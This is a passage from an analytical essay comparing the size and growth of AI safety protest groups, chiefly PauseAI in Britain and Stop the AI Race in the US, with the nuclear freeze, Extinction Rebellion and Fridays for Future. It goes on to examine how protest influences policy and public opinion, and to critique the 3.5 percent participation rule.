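PauseAI UK's most ambitious scenario is a march of one million people in Westminster. A movement that began 2026 with 300 marchers and doubled every seven months would need nearly 12 doublings, or almost seven years, to reach that size. The group instead envisions a serious but survivable AI disaster that makes millions of people afraid, after which volunteers who are already organised invite them to march.

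The reader made rough estimates of a 50 percent chance that the doubling trend would continue, a 10 percent chance of a large enough disaster and a 10 percent chance of a government response, and multiplied them to get 0.5 percent. Miller objected that the last two chances are not independent, because a disaster big enough to fill Westminster would itself make the government much more likely to act, and he put the chance of the disaster at about 30 percent. Neither man had data for these numbers, but their disagreement shows how much the plan relies on a trigger event.

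### Members, chapters and sign-ups

PauseAI wants many supporters because politicians have said they need public backing. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. They argue that policy experts can convince politicians that AI is dangerous, but that politicians will act only if voters also write to them about it.

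PauseAI UK has had some success with politicians despite its small size. More than 60 British politicians signed its open letter to Google DeepMind in August 2025, and it helped bring about a parliamentary debate that December. Miller believes that three MPs used the group's notes in their speeches. One of them later proposed the group's suggested amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A film screening in Parliament drew only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff.

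PauseAI's groups count their supporters in several ways.

| Group | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | More than 600 | September 2025 | Members |
| PauseAI | More than 700 | September 2025 | Signatures on its public statement |
| PauseAI | About 200 a month | Mid-2026 | Applications to volunteer |
| PauseAI UK | About 20 | Spring 2026 | Volunteers who work more than three hours a month behind the scenes |
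| PauseAI UK | About 100 | Spring 2026 | People who fairly reliably take part when asked |
| PauseAI France | More than 100 | Mid-2026 | Members who pay |
| Pull the Plug | About 300 | October 2026 | Members |

According to da Rui and Fournes, every PauseAI member signs a code of conduct, but it is unclear whether this rule already applied to the 600 members the group had in September 2025. At that time, barely more people had signed a PauseAI statement than had joined, which is unusual because signing normally takes far less commitment. Either the group had made little effort to collect signatures, or it defined membership fairly loosely.

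The French figure is the strictest because it counts paying members. PauseAI France pays its own staff and started ten local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026. It is unclear how Pull the Plug counts its members. They are mostly between 20 and 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry funds the group, according to Formosa Deportiva.

PauseAI has spread to new countries steadily but slowly. By its own count, it had chapters in 13 countries in September 2025 and was active in "more than 14" in February 2026. By October 2026 it had groups in 17. These figures aren't comparable with the 13 countries in Gordon's report from May 2024, which were places where a protest had happened, with or without a chapter.

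Da Rui and Fournes write that the group had "no way of tracking" participation in its campaigns until 2026, when it introduced a tool that helps people email their representatives. The first campaign to use the tool, timed for an AI summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. The number of participants was probably lower than the number of emails, since one person can send several.

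The American groups are even harder to count, because neither PauseAI US nor Stop the AI Race appears to publish a membership figure. Holly Elmore founded and leads PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI's global organisation. In *AMA*, a fundraising discussion from late 2024, she planned a protest every quarter, handing out flyers and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events in half a year. She budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries and no more than $15,000 for events. By September 2026 the two organisations had split "acrimoniously", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a blog post whose author sides with the global group.

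Other American activists are organising without marches. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its paid staff train volunteers, who recruit teams of their own. The group called a day of action for 14 November 2026, when volunteers in towns across the country would give a presentation on the risks of AI. It wrote that it was too early to know whether volunteers would stay and keep their teams going without staff. A movement built this way could grow quickly without adding anyone to the protest counts.

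Almost all of these figures come from the groups themselves, which are trying to raise money. Gates (2026) surveyed such groups in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* and warns that most of them wrote their own summaries and that nobody had independently checked the claims.

Sign-up totals are easy to inflate. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* examined Build American AI, an industry-backed group that opposes the safety campaigners and claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. The group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, or about a dollar per name. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 on everything it did in its first three years. Measured by sign-ups, Build American AI would be hundreds of times larger than PauseAI for similar spending, but sign-ups don't measure a movement's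 strength.

### The surge of September 2026

In their mid-2026 appeal, Da Rui and Fournes said they expected a trigger event and what the writers Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people than a movement's regular supporters suddenly want to take part. They argued that only a movement with an organisation already in place could make use of such a moment. The surge came about three months after the appeal.

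Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the post to Tuesday 8 September, while *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives 9 September, perhaps because of time zones. The post received more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him.

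PauseAI received 681 volunteer sign-ups in the week of Coxon's post, nearly 15 times the normal rate in mid-2026. That rate was about 200 a month, or 46 a week, which is consistent with sign-ups doubling to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack. Formosa Deportiva describes a fourfold rise in August and September, which suggests that the rate stayed near its peak only briefly.

There was about one sign-up for every 250,000 views of the post, although the view count includes repeat views and views by automated accounts.

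It is difficult to say how much of the surge Coxon caused. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, including William Saunders from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026, but neither had nearly as much effect. Coxon's post followed a summer of news about AI companies losing control of their agents, so the public may have been readier to listen. Within days the heads of the largest AI companies also called for slower development, which Hiscott and Hendrycks think drew still more attention. PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week may have recruited people too.

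Daily sign-up figures would help separate these causes, which a weekly total combines. A jump within hours of Coxon's post and before the executives' statements would suggest that the post caused it.

### Why street turnout rose less

Turnout can't have risen as much as sign-ups did. If PauseAI accounted for 150 of the February protesters, a fifteenfold increase would have meant more than 2,000 people in November, and a news agency would hardly have described that crowd as "hundreds".

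But there was little reason to expect turnout to rise in proportion. A march draws on everyone the group has recruited over the years, so a fifteenfold rise in one week's sign-ups does not mean fifteen times as many supporters. The 681 also came from all the countries where PauseAI recruits. About two-thirds of the people who signed up for the February march turned out. If a fifth of the 681 lived near enough to London to attend a march, and they turned out at the same rate, about 90 more people would have marched. Even that is probably too high, because the February sign-ups had agreed to attend a particular march, whereas the September ones had filled in a form during a week of frightening news.

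PauseAI was also short of staff and money. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that newcomers were "already arriving faster than we can take them in", and that the organisation's money would last only until October. PauseAI UK, with a budget of about £100,000 a year, had funding only until the end of June. These statements come from appeals for donations, but they are consistent with Miller's explanation that the February 2025 protest was small because he had put less work into it. People who volunteered in September and heard nothing for several weeks may have lost interest by the November march, more than ten weeks after Coxon's post.

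Americans interested in the movement had no obvious group to join. Coxon's interviews were on American television, but PauseAI's global organisation did not run the American group. Astral Codex Ten recommended joining the movement but had to offer its American readers three options: ask the global group about its progress in the US, join PauseAI US despite its faults, or join the smaller StopTheRace.

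The same post asked readers to sign a pledge to march on Washington. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, promised to hold the march only if 100,000 people signed. This condition removes one reason people stay home, the fear that only a few dozen others will show up. But no march takes place until 100,000 people have signed, so a surge of interest can add signatures without leading to a protest.

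Some supporters may also have chosen other kinds of action. Four days after the November march, the charity 80,000 Hours published *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, which listed ways for the public to help. Its first suggestion was to talk candidly to friends, family and colleagues. Humans in Control was sending volunteers to give talks. People who mainly wanted to influence politicians may have felt that an email that took less than a minute was enough.

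Understanding AI wrote in September that it was unclear how the new interest would be channelled. The November march only partly answers this, because nobody knows how many marchers had joined since the summer. The organisers could easily find out by asking marchers when they first signed up and whether this was their first protest, as researchers did at the climate protests of 2019.

### Effects on public opinion

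No study appears to have isolated the effect of an AI protest on public opinion. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. This finding could help a group decide what to put on its placards, but it doesn't show whether a march changes anyone's mind.

The polls that campaigners cite mostly show a trend that the protests are unlikely to have caused. The ten-point rise in the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys came between 2023 and 2025, when the largest British protest drew fewer than 100 people.

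The 2026 protests were larger and received much more coverage. The BBC and MIT Technology Review reported on the February march, and da Rui and Fournes write that several newspapers illustrated general articles about public worry over AI with pictures of placards demanding a pause. A crowd of 300 could have reached millions of readers this way and influenced what they thought worried people wanted. This is plausible, but PauseAI has no measurements to support it.

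Activists may also have more room to change how important people think AI is than to change which side they take. 80,000 Hours writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". A study that asked only whether people favoured regulation might therefore miss the most important effect.

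A before-and-after poll would need a very large sample to detect an AI march's effect on public opinion. Suppose that a march moved opinion by 1.2 percentage points, the average that Brehm and Gruhl found for German climate protests, and that opinion was evenly split beforehand. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, pollsters would need about 27,000 respondents before the march and another 27,000 after it. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the sample to about 8,000 people, if their two answers were correlated at 0.7.

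The true effect is probably smaller. The German protests all appeared on the main evening news, while many people never heard of the London marches. If 5 percent of adults noticed a march and it won over one in ten of them, national opinion would move by half a point. Detecting a shift that small would take nearly six times as many respondents.

Even with a sample that large, September 2026 would be a poor month to study, because Coxon's resignation, the executives' statements and the protests fell within days of each other and a poll could not separate their effects. The marches of 21 November and 5 December are better candidates, since the organisers chose the dates in advance rather than in response to the news. A researcher would need dated interviews from the weeks before and after each march, with the same questions about concern, salience and support for a pause. The survey should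 also ask whether people had heard of the march, as Kenward and Brick's did for Extinction Rebellion.

Comparing towns would require far more protests than the movement has held. Researchers could compare hundreds of German counties with and without school strikes, but most AI protests have taken place in a few large cities, which differ from other places in many ways. Humans in Control's presentations could offer a better test because they can take place anywhere. If the group chose 50 of 100 willing towns at random to go first, a survey of all 100 before the other 50 had their turn would measure the effect of the talks, though marches might work differently.

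A survey experiment is the easiest to run now. Researchers could randomly assign respondents to see either a news report on the February march or an unrelated story, then ask everyone the same questions about AI. A third group could see a report on Coxon's resignation, which would show whether a protest adds anything to a warning from inside the industry. A few thousand respondents would be enough to detect a moderate effect, because everyone in the first group would have seen the report on the march. To estimate the effect on the whole country, researchers would also need to know how many people ordinarily see such a report and how long it influences them.

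## The four movements side by side

In November 2026, AI safety activism was 42 months old. The nuclear freeze campaign reached that age in October 1983, 16 months after the Central Park rally. Extinction Rebellion reached it in April 2022, three years after its supporters occupied central London.

The table shows the largest protest each movement had held by five different ages, so a figure repeats until the movement holds a larger protest. An empty cell means no usable count exists. The Fridays for Future figures are for Germany, which has the best national counts, but the movement's age is counted from Greta Thunberg's first strike in Sweden.

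| | Nuclear freeze, US | Extinction Rebellion, Britain | Fridays for Future, Germany | AI safety activism, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | April 1980 | October 2018 | August 2018 | May 2023 |
| Peak event by month 6 | | 20,000 or more | | About 20 |
| Peak event by month 12 | | 20,000 or more | 300,000 | About 20 |
| Peak event by month 24 | | 20,000 or more | 1.4 million | About 20 |
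| Peak event by month 36 | 750,000 to 1 million | 20,000 or more | 1.4 million | 300 |
| Peak event by month 42 | 750,000 to 1 million | 20,000 or more | 1.4 million | 300 to 900 |
| National population | 232 million | 67 million | 83 million | 69 million |
| Peak event by month 42, percent of population | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.03 or more | 1.7 | 0.0004 to 0.0013 |
| Members or nearest equivalent | 2.3 million petition signatures | 3,754 voters in an internal poll | | 300 members of Pull the Plug |
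| Members or equivalent, percent of population | 1.0 | 0.006 | | 0.0004 |

The freeze campaign's turnout of 750,000 to one million was 0.32 to 0.43 percent of a US population of about 232 million. The 1.4 million people who demonstrated in Germany in September 2019 were about one in 59 of the population, and the 300 who marched in London in February 2026 were about one in 230,000 of the British population. A British march would need 220,000 to 300,000 people to match the freeze campaign's share.

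Extinction Rebellion is the closest of the three in size. Its organisers claimed that tens of thousands of people took part in its ten-day occupation, and the table uses 20,000, the lowest number that fits that phrase. That is 67 times the peak crowd at the February march. But the occupation's total includes everyone who came at any time, so it is fairer to compare it with the 500 people who came over the whole day in February, which gives a ratio of 40.

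The gap in committed supporters is smaller. The 3,754 activists who voted in Extinction Rebellion's poll outnumber Pull the Plug's members by about 13 to one. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest Extinction Rebellion was better at bringing out people beyond its core. Its occupation drew at least five people for every activist who later voted. PauseAI UK had about 100 reliable supporters in spring 2026 and accounted for perhaps 150 of February's marchers.

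Using American figures for AI would not change the ranking. On 11 July 2026 the group Stop the AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026) put the crowd at about 400. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle, put it at just over 200. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, a picture report for Mission Local, wrote of hundreds. Even 400 people would be about 0.0001 percent of the US population.

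The largest AI protest so far may be a national walkout on 20 October 2026, which has no published attendance total. Activists in 50 American cities and college campuses demanded a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About two dozen stood outside OpenAI's office. At Purchase College, north of New York City, dozens of students took part, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If 25 to 50 people came to each of 50 places, the total was between 1,250 and 2,500, or at most 0.0007 percent of Americans. That estimate is based on only two sites, and the rallies in New York and Los Angeles may have been much larger.

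### How much the start date matters

Measuring a few weeks earlier or later can completely change a figure in the table. Fridays for Future held its first global strike three weeks after its six-month mark. About 300,000 people took part in Germany that day, while all the German strikes up to the end of January had drawn about 50,000 combined. If the first row of the table were for month 7, Fridays for Future would be far ahead of Extinction Rebellion.

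A larger change is to date AI safety activism from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought in hundreds of volunteers. The London march of 21 November then took place 74 days into the movement. Fridays for Future reached the same age on 2 November 2018, when strikers gathered in 19 places in Sweden and the crowds were still small. At that age the freeze campaign had attracted almost no attention, while Extinction Rebellion had already brought thousands of people onto London's bridges. AI safety activism would then be ahead of the freeze, roughly level with Fridays for Future and behind Extinction Rebellion.

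To keep pace with Fridays for Future from a September start, AI safety activists would need about 250,000 people to protest in Britain on a single day by early April 2027. That is the same share of the population as protested in Germany in March 2019.

But starting the clock in September favours AI safety activism over the others. PauseAI was 40 months old by then and had groups in many countries, so the movement would start with an organisation already in place. If the clock starts at a trigger event for AI, it should for the other movements too. The freeze would then start in November 1980, when three Massachusetts districts voted for it and the press began to notice, and the Central Park rally would come at 19 months instead of 26. Extinction Rebellion would start with its April 2019 occupation and Fridays for Future with its first global strike. Both would therefore begin with huge crowds,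 and AI safety activism would again be last.

The movements can also be dated from earlier starting points. SANE, one of the groups behind the Central Park rally, was founded in 1957, so the rally came after about 25 years of American campaigning against nuclear weapons. Climate campaigners marched in London in 2009, nearly ten years before Extinction Rebellion blocked roads there. Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence that the climate movement spent decades on grassroots organising before its defining moment.

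AI also has a history of earlier protest. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google withdrew from it. Counting from then, AI activism is about eight years old. The disarmament and climate causes were older than that when they had their largest protests, so by this measure the AI movement is not yet late. But the Google protest was about military work and had little to do with a pause, so counting it stretches the definition of the movement.

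AI safety activism therefore has the smallest crowds of the four movements for nearly every choice of start date. That choice mainly affects whether the small crowds are a sign that the movement is failing or that it is still young.

### Why the earlier movements grew faster

The freeze campaign inherited much of its organisation from peace groups and churches, while PauseAI had to build its own from a handful of people.

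Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, is an attempt to close that gap. According to KQED, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organisations, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. Within about two months the group had protests in 50 places, while PauseAI had needed a year to reach 13 countries. The known crowds were small, though, so the partners seem to have supplied places and organisers faster than marchers. There is no evidence of how hard each partner pressed its members to come.

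The earlier movements also protested against threats the public already understood. Americans had known since 1945 what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and Britons had heard about climate change for decades. PauseAI, by contrast, held its first protest six months after the release of ChatGPT. In Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab described the public in 2025 as "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it" and thought the risks felt too abstract and distant to make people angry. Polls since then have found that most people think AI is advancing too fast, but fewer treat it as a pressing issue.

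It was easy to invite people through schools and churches because they already knew one another. AI safety groups have nothing comparable. The closest is probably the AI industry, whose employees work in a few neighbourhoods of a few cities. Hindustan Times reports that AI professionals and university students joined the July march. But an AI researcher risks far more by protesting against an employer than a pupil does by missing a Friday lesson.

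Organizers of the October walkout borrowed the school strikers' method by asking students across the country to leave class on the same day. The walkout lasted one day, while the school strikes were weekly.

AI safety activists also have more people to persuade, and their demands have kept changing. The freeze campaign made a one-sentence demand of one president and one Congress. At its July march, Stop the AI Race wanted the heads of the AI companies to promise to pause if every other major company did. On 17 September its marchers asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency and also called for a global treaty, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In October the group joined a walkout aimed at Congress. On 14 November its supporters called on the US and Chinese governments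 to negotiate a ban on superintelligence, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»: Συγκέντρωση διαμαρτυρίας στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο*, a Greek report based on the news agency AFP.

All of these demands point towards a pause, and each suited its moment because the presidents were about to meet. But a supporter could not easily say who had to do what for the campaign to win. This can't be the main reason for the small crowds, since Fridays for Future also had many targets and still grew. In Germany, however, each of its strikes targeted a government that the strikers or their parents could vote out.

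Trigger events raised turnout in San Francisco less than one would expect. Social Change Lab argues that they amplify movements that already exist. The September resignation had a huge audience, and the movement already had an organiser, a route and a following in the city. Nine days later, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen protesters in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, and Africanews reported "dozens". That rally was on a Thursday and the October walkout was on a Tuesday, but the July march was on a Saturday, so the fairest comparison is with Saturday 14 November, when about 150 people came, according to enikos.gr. That is fewer than in July, although the news about AI had become much more alarming.

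The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities for that November day, so some supporters who would once have travelled to San Francisco may have had a rally closer to home. Even so, the San Francisco figures don't show a jump like those that followed Extinction Rebellion's first weeks and the first global school strike.

### The famous cases and the forgotten ones

People remember the freeze campaign, Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future because they grew large. Any ordinary protest group will look like a failure beside them, which makes the comparison unfair.

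Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 new protest groups start, ten eventually become mass movements, and eight of those ten do so within 42 months. A new group has a 1 percent chance of becoming a mass movement. After 42 months, 992 groups are still small and two of them will grow later, so a group that is still small has a chance of about 0.2 percent, a fifth of what it had at the start. But about 99 percent of the groups are in the same position, and a comparison with the eight fast successes would hide that.

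The answer depends on how many groups stay small and how many large movements start slowly. No published count of either seems to exist for protest groups in general, but the Crowd Counting Consortium's records could supply one for the United States. A researcher could list every group that organised its first protest in 2018 and record the size of its largest event 42 months later. The pandemic would complicate the results for that year's groups, and the list would miss groups that never held a protest.

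European opposition to genetically modified crops is a useful slower case. Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in several AI protests, studied it in *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*. Campaigners began work in the 1980s, but the events that turned the public against the crops came in 1997 and 1998. Among the causes he lists are the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved modified crops. By 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new modified crops. Harrison describes the campaigns as small, so crowd size would have been a poor guide to their prospects.

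The comparison between genetically modified crops and AI is imperfect. Farmers and food companies could do without modified crops, and shoppers could refuse to buy them. Harrison himself thinks that campaigns aimed at AI companies are unlikely to stop development, because they respond less to short-term profit than the biotechnology firms did.

German opponents of nuclear power took even longer. They were campaigning in the 1970s. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that governed from 1998 to 2005 agreed to phase the reactors out slowly. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the 2011 Fukushima accident set off mass protests. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

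These cases show that a protest movement can wait many years for its trigger event and then win, but not how often that happens, because they also became famous by succeeding. Campaigners who waited as long for an event that never came are much harder to find.

### Harrison's estimates of protest influence

Campaigners want crowds mainly to change policy, and Harrison tried to estimate how far protest had restrained several past technologies. For each case he gave a range for how much protest changed the probability of an outcome. For example, if a ban had a 30 percent chance without protest and 50 percent with it, the influence would be 20 percentage points.

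| Outcome | Influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cuts to UK emissions from policy changes in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in cooling the planet | 30 to 60 |
| European halt to approvals of modified crops | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze" | 20 to 40 |
| German phase-out of nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| Arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5 to 15 |
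| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |

Harrison made the estimates during a summer research project, after two to five hours of reading on each case. He described them as uncertain and asked specialists to correct him. The ranges are his own judgements, although he called them confidence intervals.

Harrison also changed the definition after publishing the ranges. At first he subtracted the probability of the outcome without protest from 100 percent. A reader pointed out that this treats the outcome as certain given the protests, merely because it happened. In the example above, the original method would give 70 points instead of 20. Harrison accepted the criticism, but it is unclear whether he recalculated the ranges. If he did not, they are probably all too high.

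The estimate for British climate policy looks the least reliable. Harrison credits Extinction Rebellion with bringing the net zero law forward by one to three years and with encouraging local councils to adopt earlier targets. The claim about councils is plausible, as many declared climate emergencies in 2019. But ministers had begun to reconsider the national target before the group's first public action, and crediting the group with 40 to 70 points of influence on the whole package leaves little to attribute to that earlier reconsideration or to the school strikes.

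The two freeze estimates fit the historical evidence better, although one of the outcomes is vague. Reagan never moved towards a freeze, but he changed what he said about nuclear war. An influence of 20 to 40 points on his language seems reasonable and might be low. The much smaller figure for the treaties allows for other causes, above all a new Soviet leader.

Harrison's cases also show that a movement's influence depends only loosely on its size. The SCoPEx researchers had planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would not release any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, wrote an open letter against it. About a month later, without any mass protest, the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. However, the opponents faced a university, which had a reputation to protect and little money at stake.

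One reader objected that none of the industries in Harrison's cases could spend as much on lobbying as AI companies could. Harrison replied that the 2010 extension of German reactor lives had been worth about €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies, and that Germany had closed the reactors anyway. His answer shows that governments sometimes override very large commercial interests, but it doesn't address rivalry between the United States and China, which gives governments their own reason to resist a pause. Sweden, which gave up a nuclear weapons programme, and Kazakhstan, which gave up an arsenal, are closer to that situation, but Harrison gives protest only a small role in both.

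### Whether a popular movement could do harm

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that faster growth would not be good for AI safety, contrary to what this comparison has assumed so far. He published the essay shortly before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025.

He doubts that technical worries about losing control of AI can sustain a mass movement, so its leaders would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies. Those issues are easier to campaign on, and he expects them to take over the movement, especially before the 2028 presidential election.

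He also thinks AI safety needs demands that can change. A campaign that had committed to a pause at the level of GPT-4, or to limits on systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, would now be defending an outdated policy. Experts can abandon such a proposal quickly, but supporters of a popular movement may see the change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see how many people were dying. AI safety leaders would struggle to show their followers that a change of demand was working, because a fall in the risk of extinction isn't visible.

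Leicht also worries that a movement would damage existing support. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he attributes this partly to their belief that public opposition was genuine. Politicians treat a small protest as a sign of much wider public opinion. If they learn that donors paid to organise it, they may dismiss that wider opinion too. Expert groups that share those donors could then take the blame for whatever the protesters do. He prefers narrow organisations with their own constituencies, such as artists concerned about copyright or the youth group Encode.

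Events since then support Leicht's prediction that other causes would enter the movement. Marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 complained of rising rents, job losses and environmental harm as well as existential risk, according to Financial Express. One sign at the October walkout read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". These issues have not yet displaced the demand for a pause, which the walkout's organisers shared. Leicht feared that a broader coalition would dilute the message, but it has also given the movement its best chance so far of reaching 50 cities at once.

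PauseAI's leaders accept that a mass movement could drift or turn against AI in general, but say they have designed their organisation to prevent this. They want one clear demand because nobody can rally behind a list of qualified policies. They would support a better measure than a pause if one emerged. Their demand names no computing limit, so it is less likely to go out of date than Leicht's examples. But Leicht could answer that politicians can easily satisfy a general demand with a weak measure, as the House of Representatives did when it passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983.

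The freeze campaign only partly supports his fear that a movement would discredit its cause. Reagan's claims of Soviet manipulation hurt the campaign's reputation but barely changed support for a freeze.

The charge of artificial support is also harder to make against the volunteers of September 2026, who came forward after a resignation that no campaign group had arranged. It fits paid organising better, including the sign-ups that the industry itself bought. PauseAI's budget also does not match Leicht's description of the push to build a movement as "well-funded".

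Leicht concedes in a footnote that PauseAI played a tiny part in defeating the ban on state laws compared with the campaign by the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. He thinks PauseAI's small role is the only reason the movement's opponents could not dismiss resistance to the ban as manufactured. A movement of a few hundred marchers gives them little to attack. They would have more reason to attack it if its crowds grew as large as Extinction Rebellion's, but by then it would also have more supporters to answer them.

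## The claim that 3.5 percent participation brings success

All four movements fell well short of 3.5 percent of the population, the share that many campaigners believe guarantees success. The German school strikes of September 2019 came closest, at about 1.7 percent. The 3.5 percent figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied attempts to bring down governments. Extinction Rebellion based its strategy partly on it, and Americans protesting against Donald Trump revived it in 2025.

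### What Chenoweth and Stephan counted

In 2006, while finishing a doctorate on terrorism, Chenoweth attended a workshop on civil resistance, which means unarmed methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. The organisers cited movements including those that removed Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Chenoweth suspected that these were outliers and could name failures, such as Tiananmen Square. Another participant, the political scientist Maria Stephan, suggested testing the idea properly, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

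Stephan and Chenoweth built a database of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and a "maximalist" goal, such as overthrowing a government, ending a foreign occupation or winning independence. In the 2008 article that first reported the results, they defined a campaign as a durable, organised series of events, so one large march would not have qualified. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

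For nonviolent campaigns, participation usually meant the number of people at the largest single demonstration. The researchers did not add up turnout over the life of a campaign, according to Commons Library, an online library for activists. This is stricter than the peak-event measure used for the four movements, which can include a linked series of protests. Only the largest demonstration during Extinction Rebellion's ten days in London would have counted.

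A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its whole goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The Indian independence movement counted only as a partial success because Britain took more than a year after the movement's peak to leave India. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, gives a different time limit, two years from the end of the campaign, which would allow more slow victories to count as successes.

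The 3.5 percent figure does not appear in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Chenoweth worked it out afterwards while preparing for a workshop with activists. The political scientist Mark Lichbach had earlier estimated that no government could survive if 5 percent of its people rose up against it, and Chenoweth checked the database to see whether the true number was lower. In *The success of nonviolent civil resistance*, a 2013 TEDx talk in Boulder, Colorado, Chenoweth announced that no campaign had failed after winning the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 percent of the population. Many had succeeded with far less, and every campaign above 3.5 percent was nonviolent.

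### How few campaigns passed the line

The successes cited as passing 3.5 percent include the People Power movement in the Philippines, the Singing Revolution in Estonia, the Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia, the fall of communism in Albania, the Rose Revolution in Georgia and the Cedar Revolution in Lebanon. Later additions include protests in Egypt in 2012 and 2013 and in Sudan from 2019. The Egyptian protests ended with the army taking power, so they succeeded only in the sense that the government fell.

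Six of those eight took place before the original data ended in 2006. If campaigns of this size failed a quarter of the time, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that all six succeeded. To show with 95 percent confidence that such campaigns fail less than 5 percent of the time, a researcher would need 59 successes and no failures. The original list may have been somewhat longer than six, but nobody has suggested that it came close to 59.

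The six successes are still evidence that size helps. If large campaigns succeeded only as often as nonviolent campaigns in general, about 53 percent of the time, the chance of all six succeeding would be about 2 percent. But the claim that larger campaigns win more often is weaker than the claim that campaigns above 3.5 percent participation always win.

Choosing the threshold after looking at the results creates a further problem. In any set of campaigns, unless the largest one failed, every campaign larger than the biggest failed one succeeded, so there will always be some size above which no campaign has failed. That size depends on a single failure, and one larger failure would raise it.

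Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, first published in April 2020, reports that an uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed decisively although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine adds Brunei as a second such failure. Both were small monarchies with strong foreign backers. Britain backed Brunei, and Saudi Arabia backed Bahrain and sent troops there.

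Brunei's 1962 revolt falls within the period of the original data, so the 2013 claim was wrong even about the past it described. Brunei then had fewer than 100,000 people, and a crowd of 3,500 would have passed the 3.5 percent threshold. The same share in Britain would take millions of people, which makes it seem doubtful that one threshold applies to every country.

Hong Kong may be another exception. The New European points out that two million people joined the pro-democracy protests there, out of a population of about seven million. Even if that count was eight times too high, the crowd was still more than 3.5 percent of the population. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had set off the protests, but the protesters did not win democracy. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which demand one treats as the goal.

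The database may also be missing failed nonviolent campaigns, which may leave less of a historical record than armed revolts and famous victories. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) describes an earlier check of South America that found 13 campaigns missing from the database. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the check may have used different criteria for what counts as a campaign.

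Dworschak simulated the effect of such gaps. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough to overturn the book's main statistical finding, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. His fullest calculations covered only 134 of the 323 campaigns, because the others lacked some of the data. The gaps probably matter less for the 3.5 percent claim, since historians are unlikely to overlook a crowd that makes up so much of a country's population. Any missing exception is most likely to be in a very small country.

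### Whether crowds cause victories

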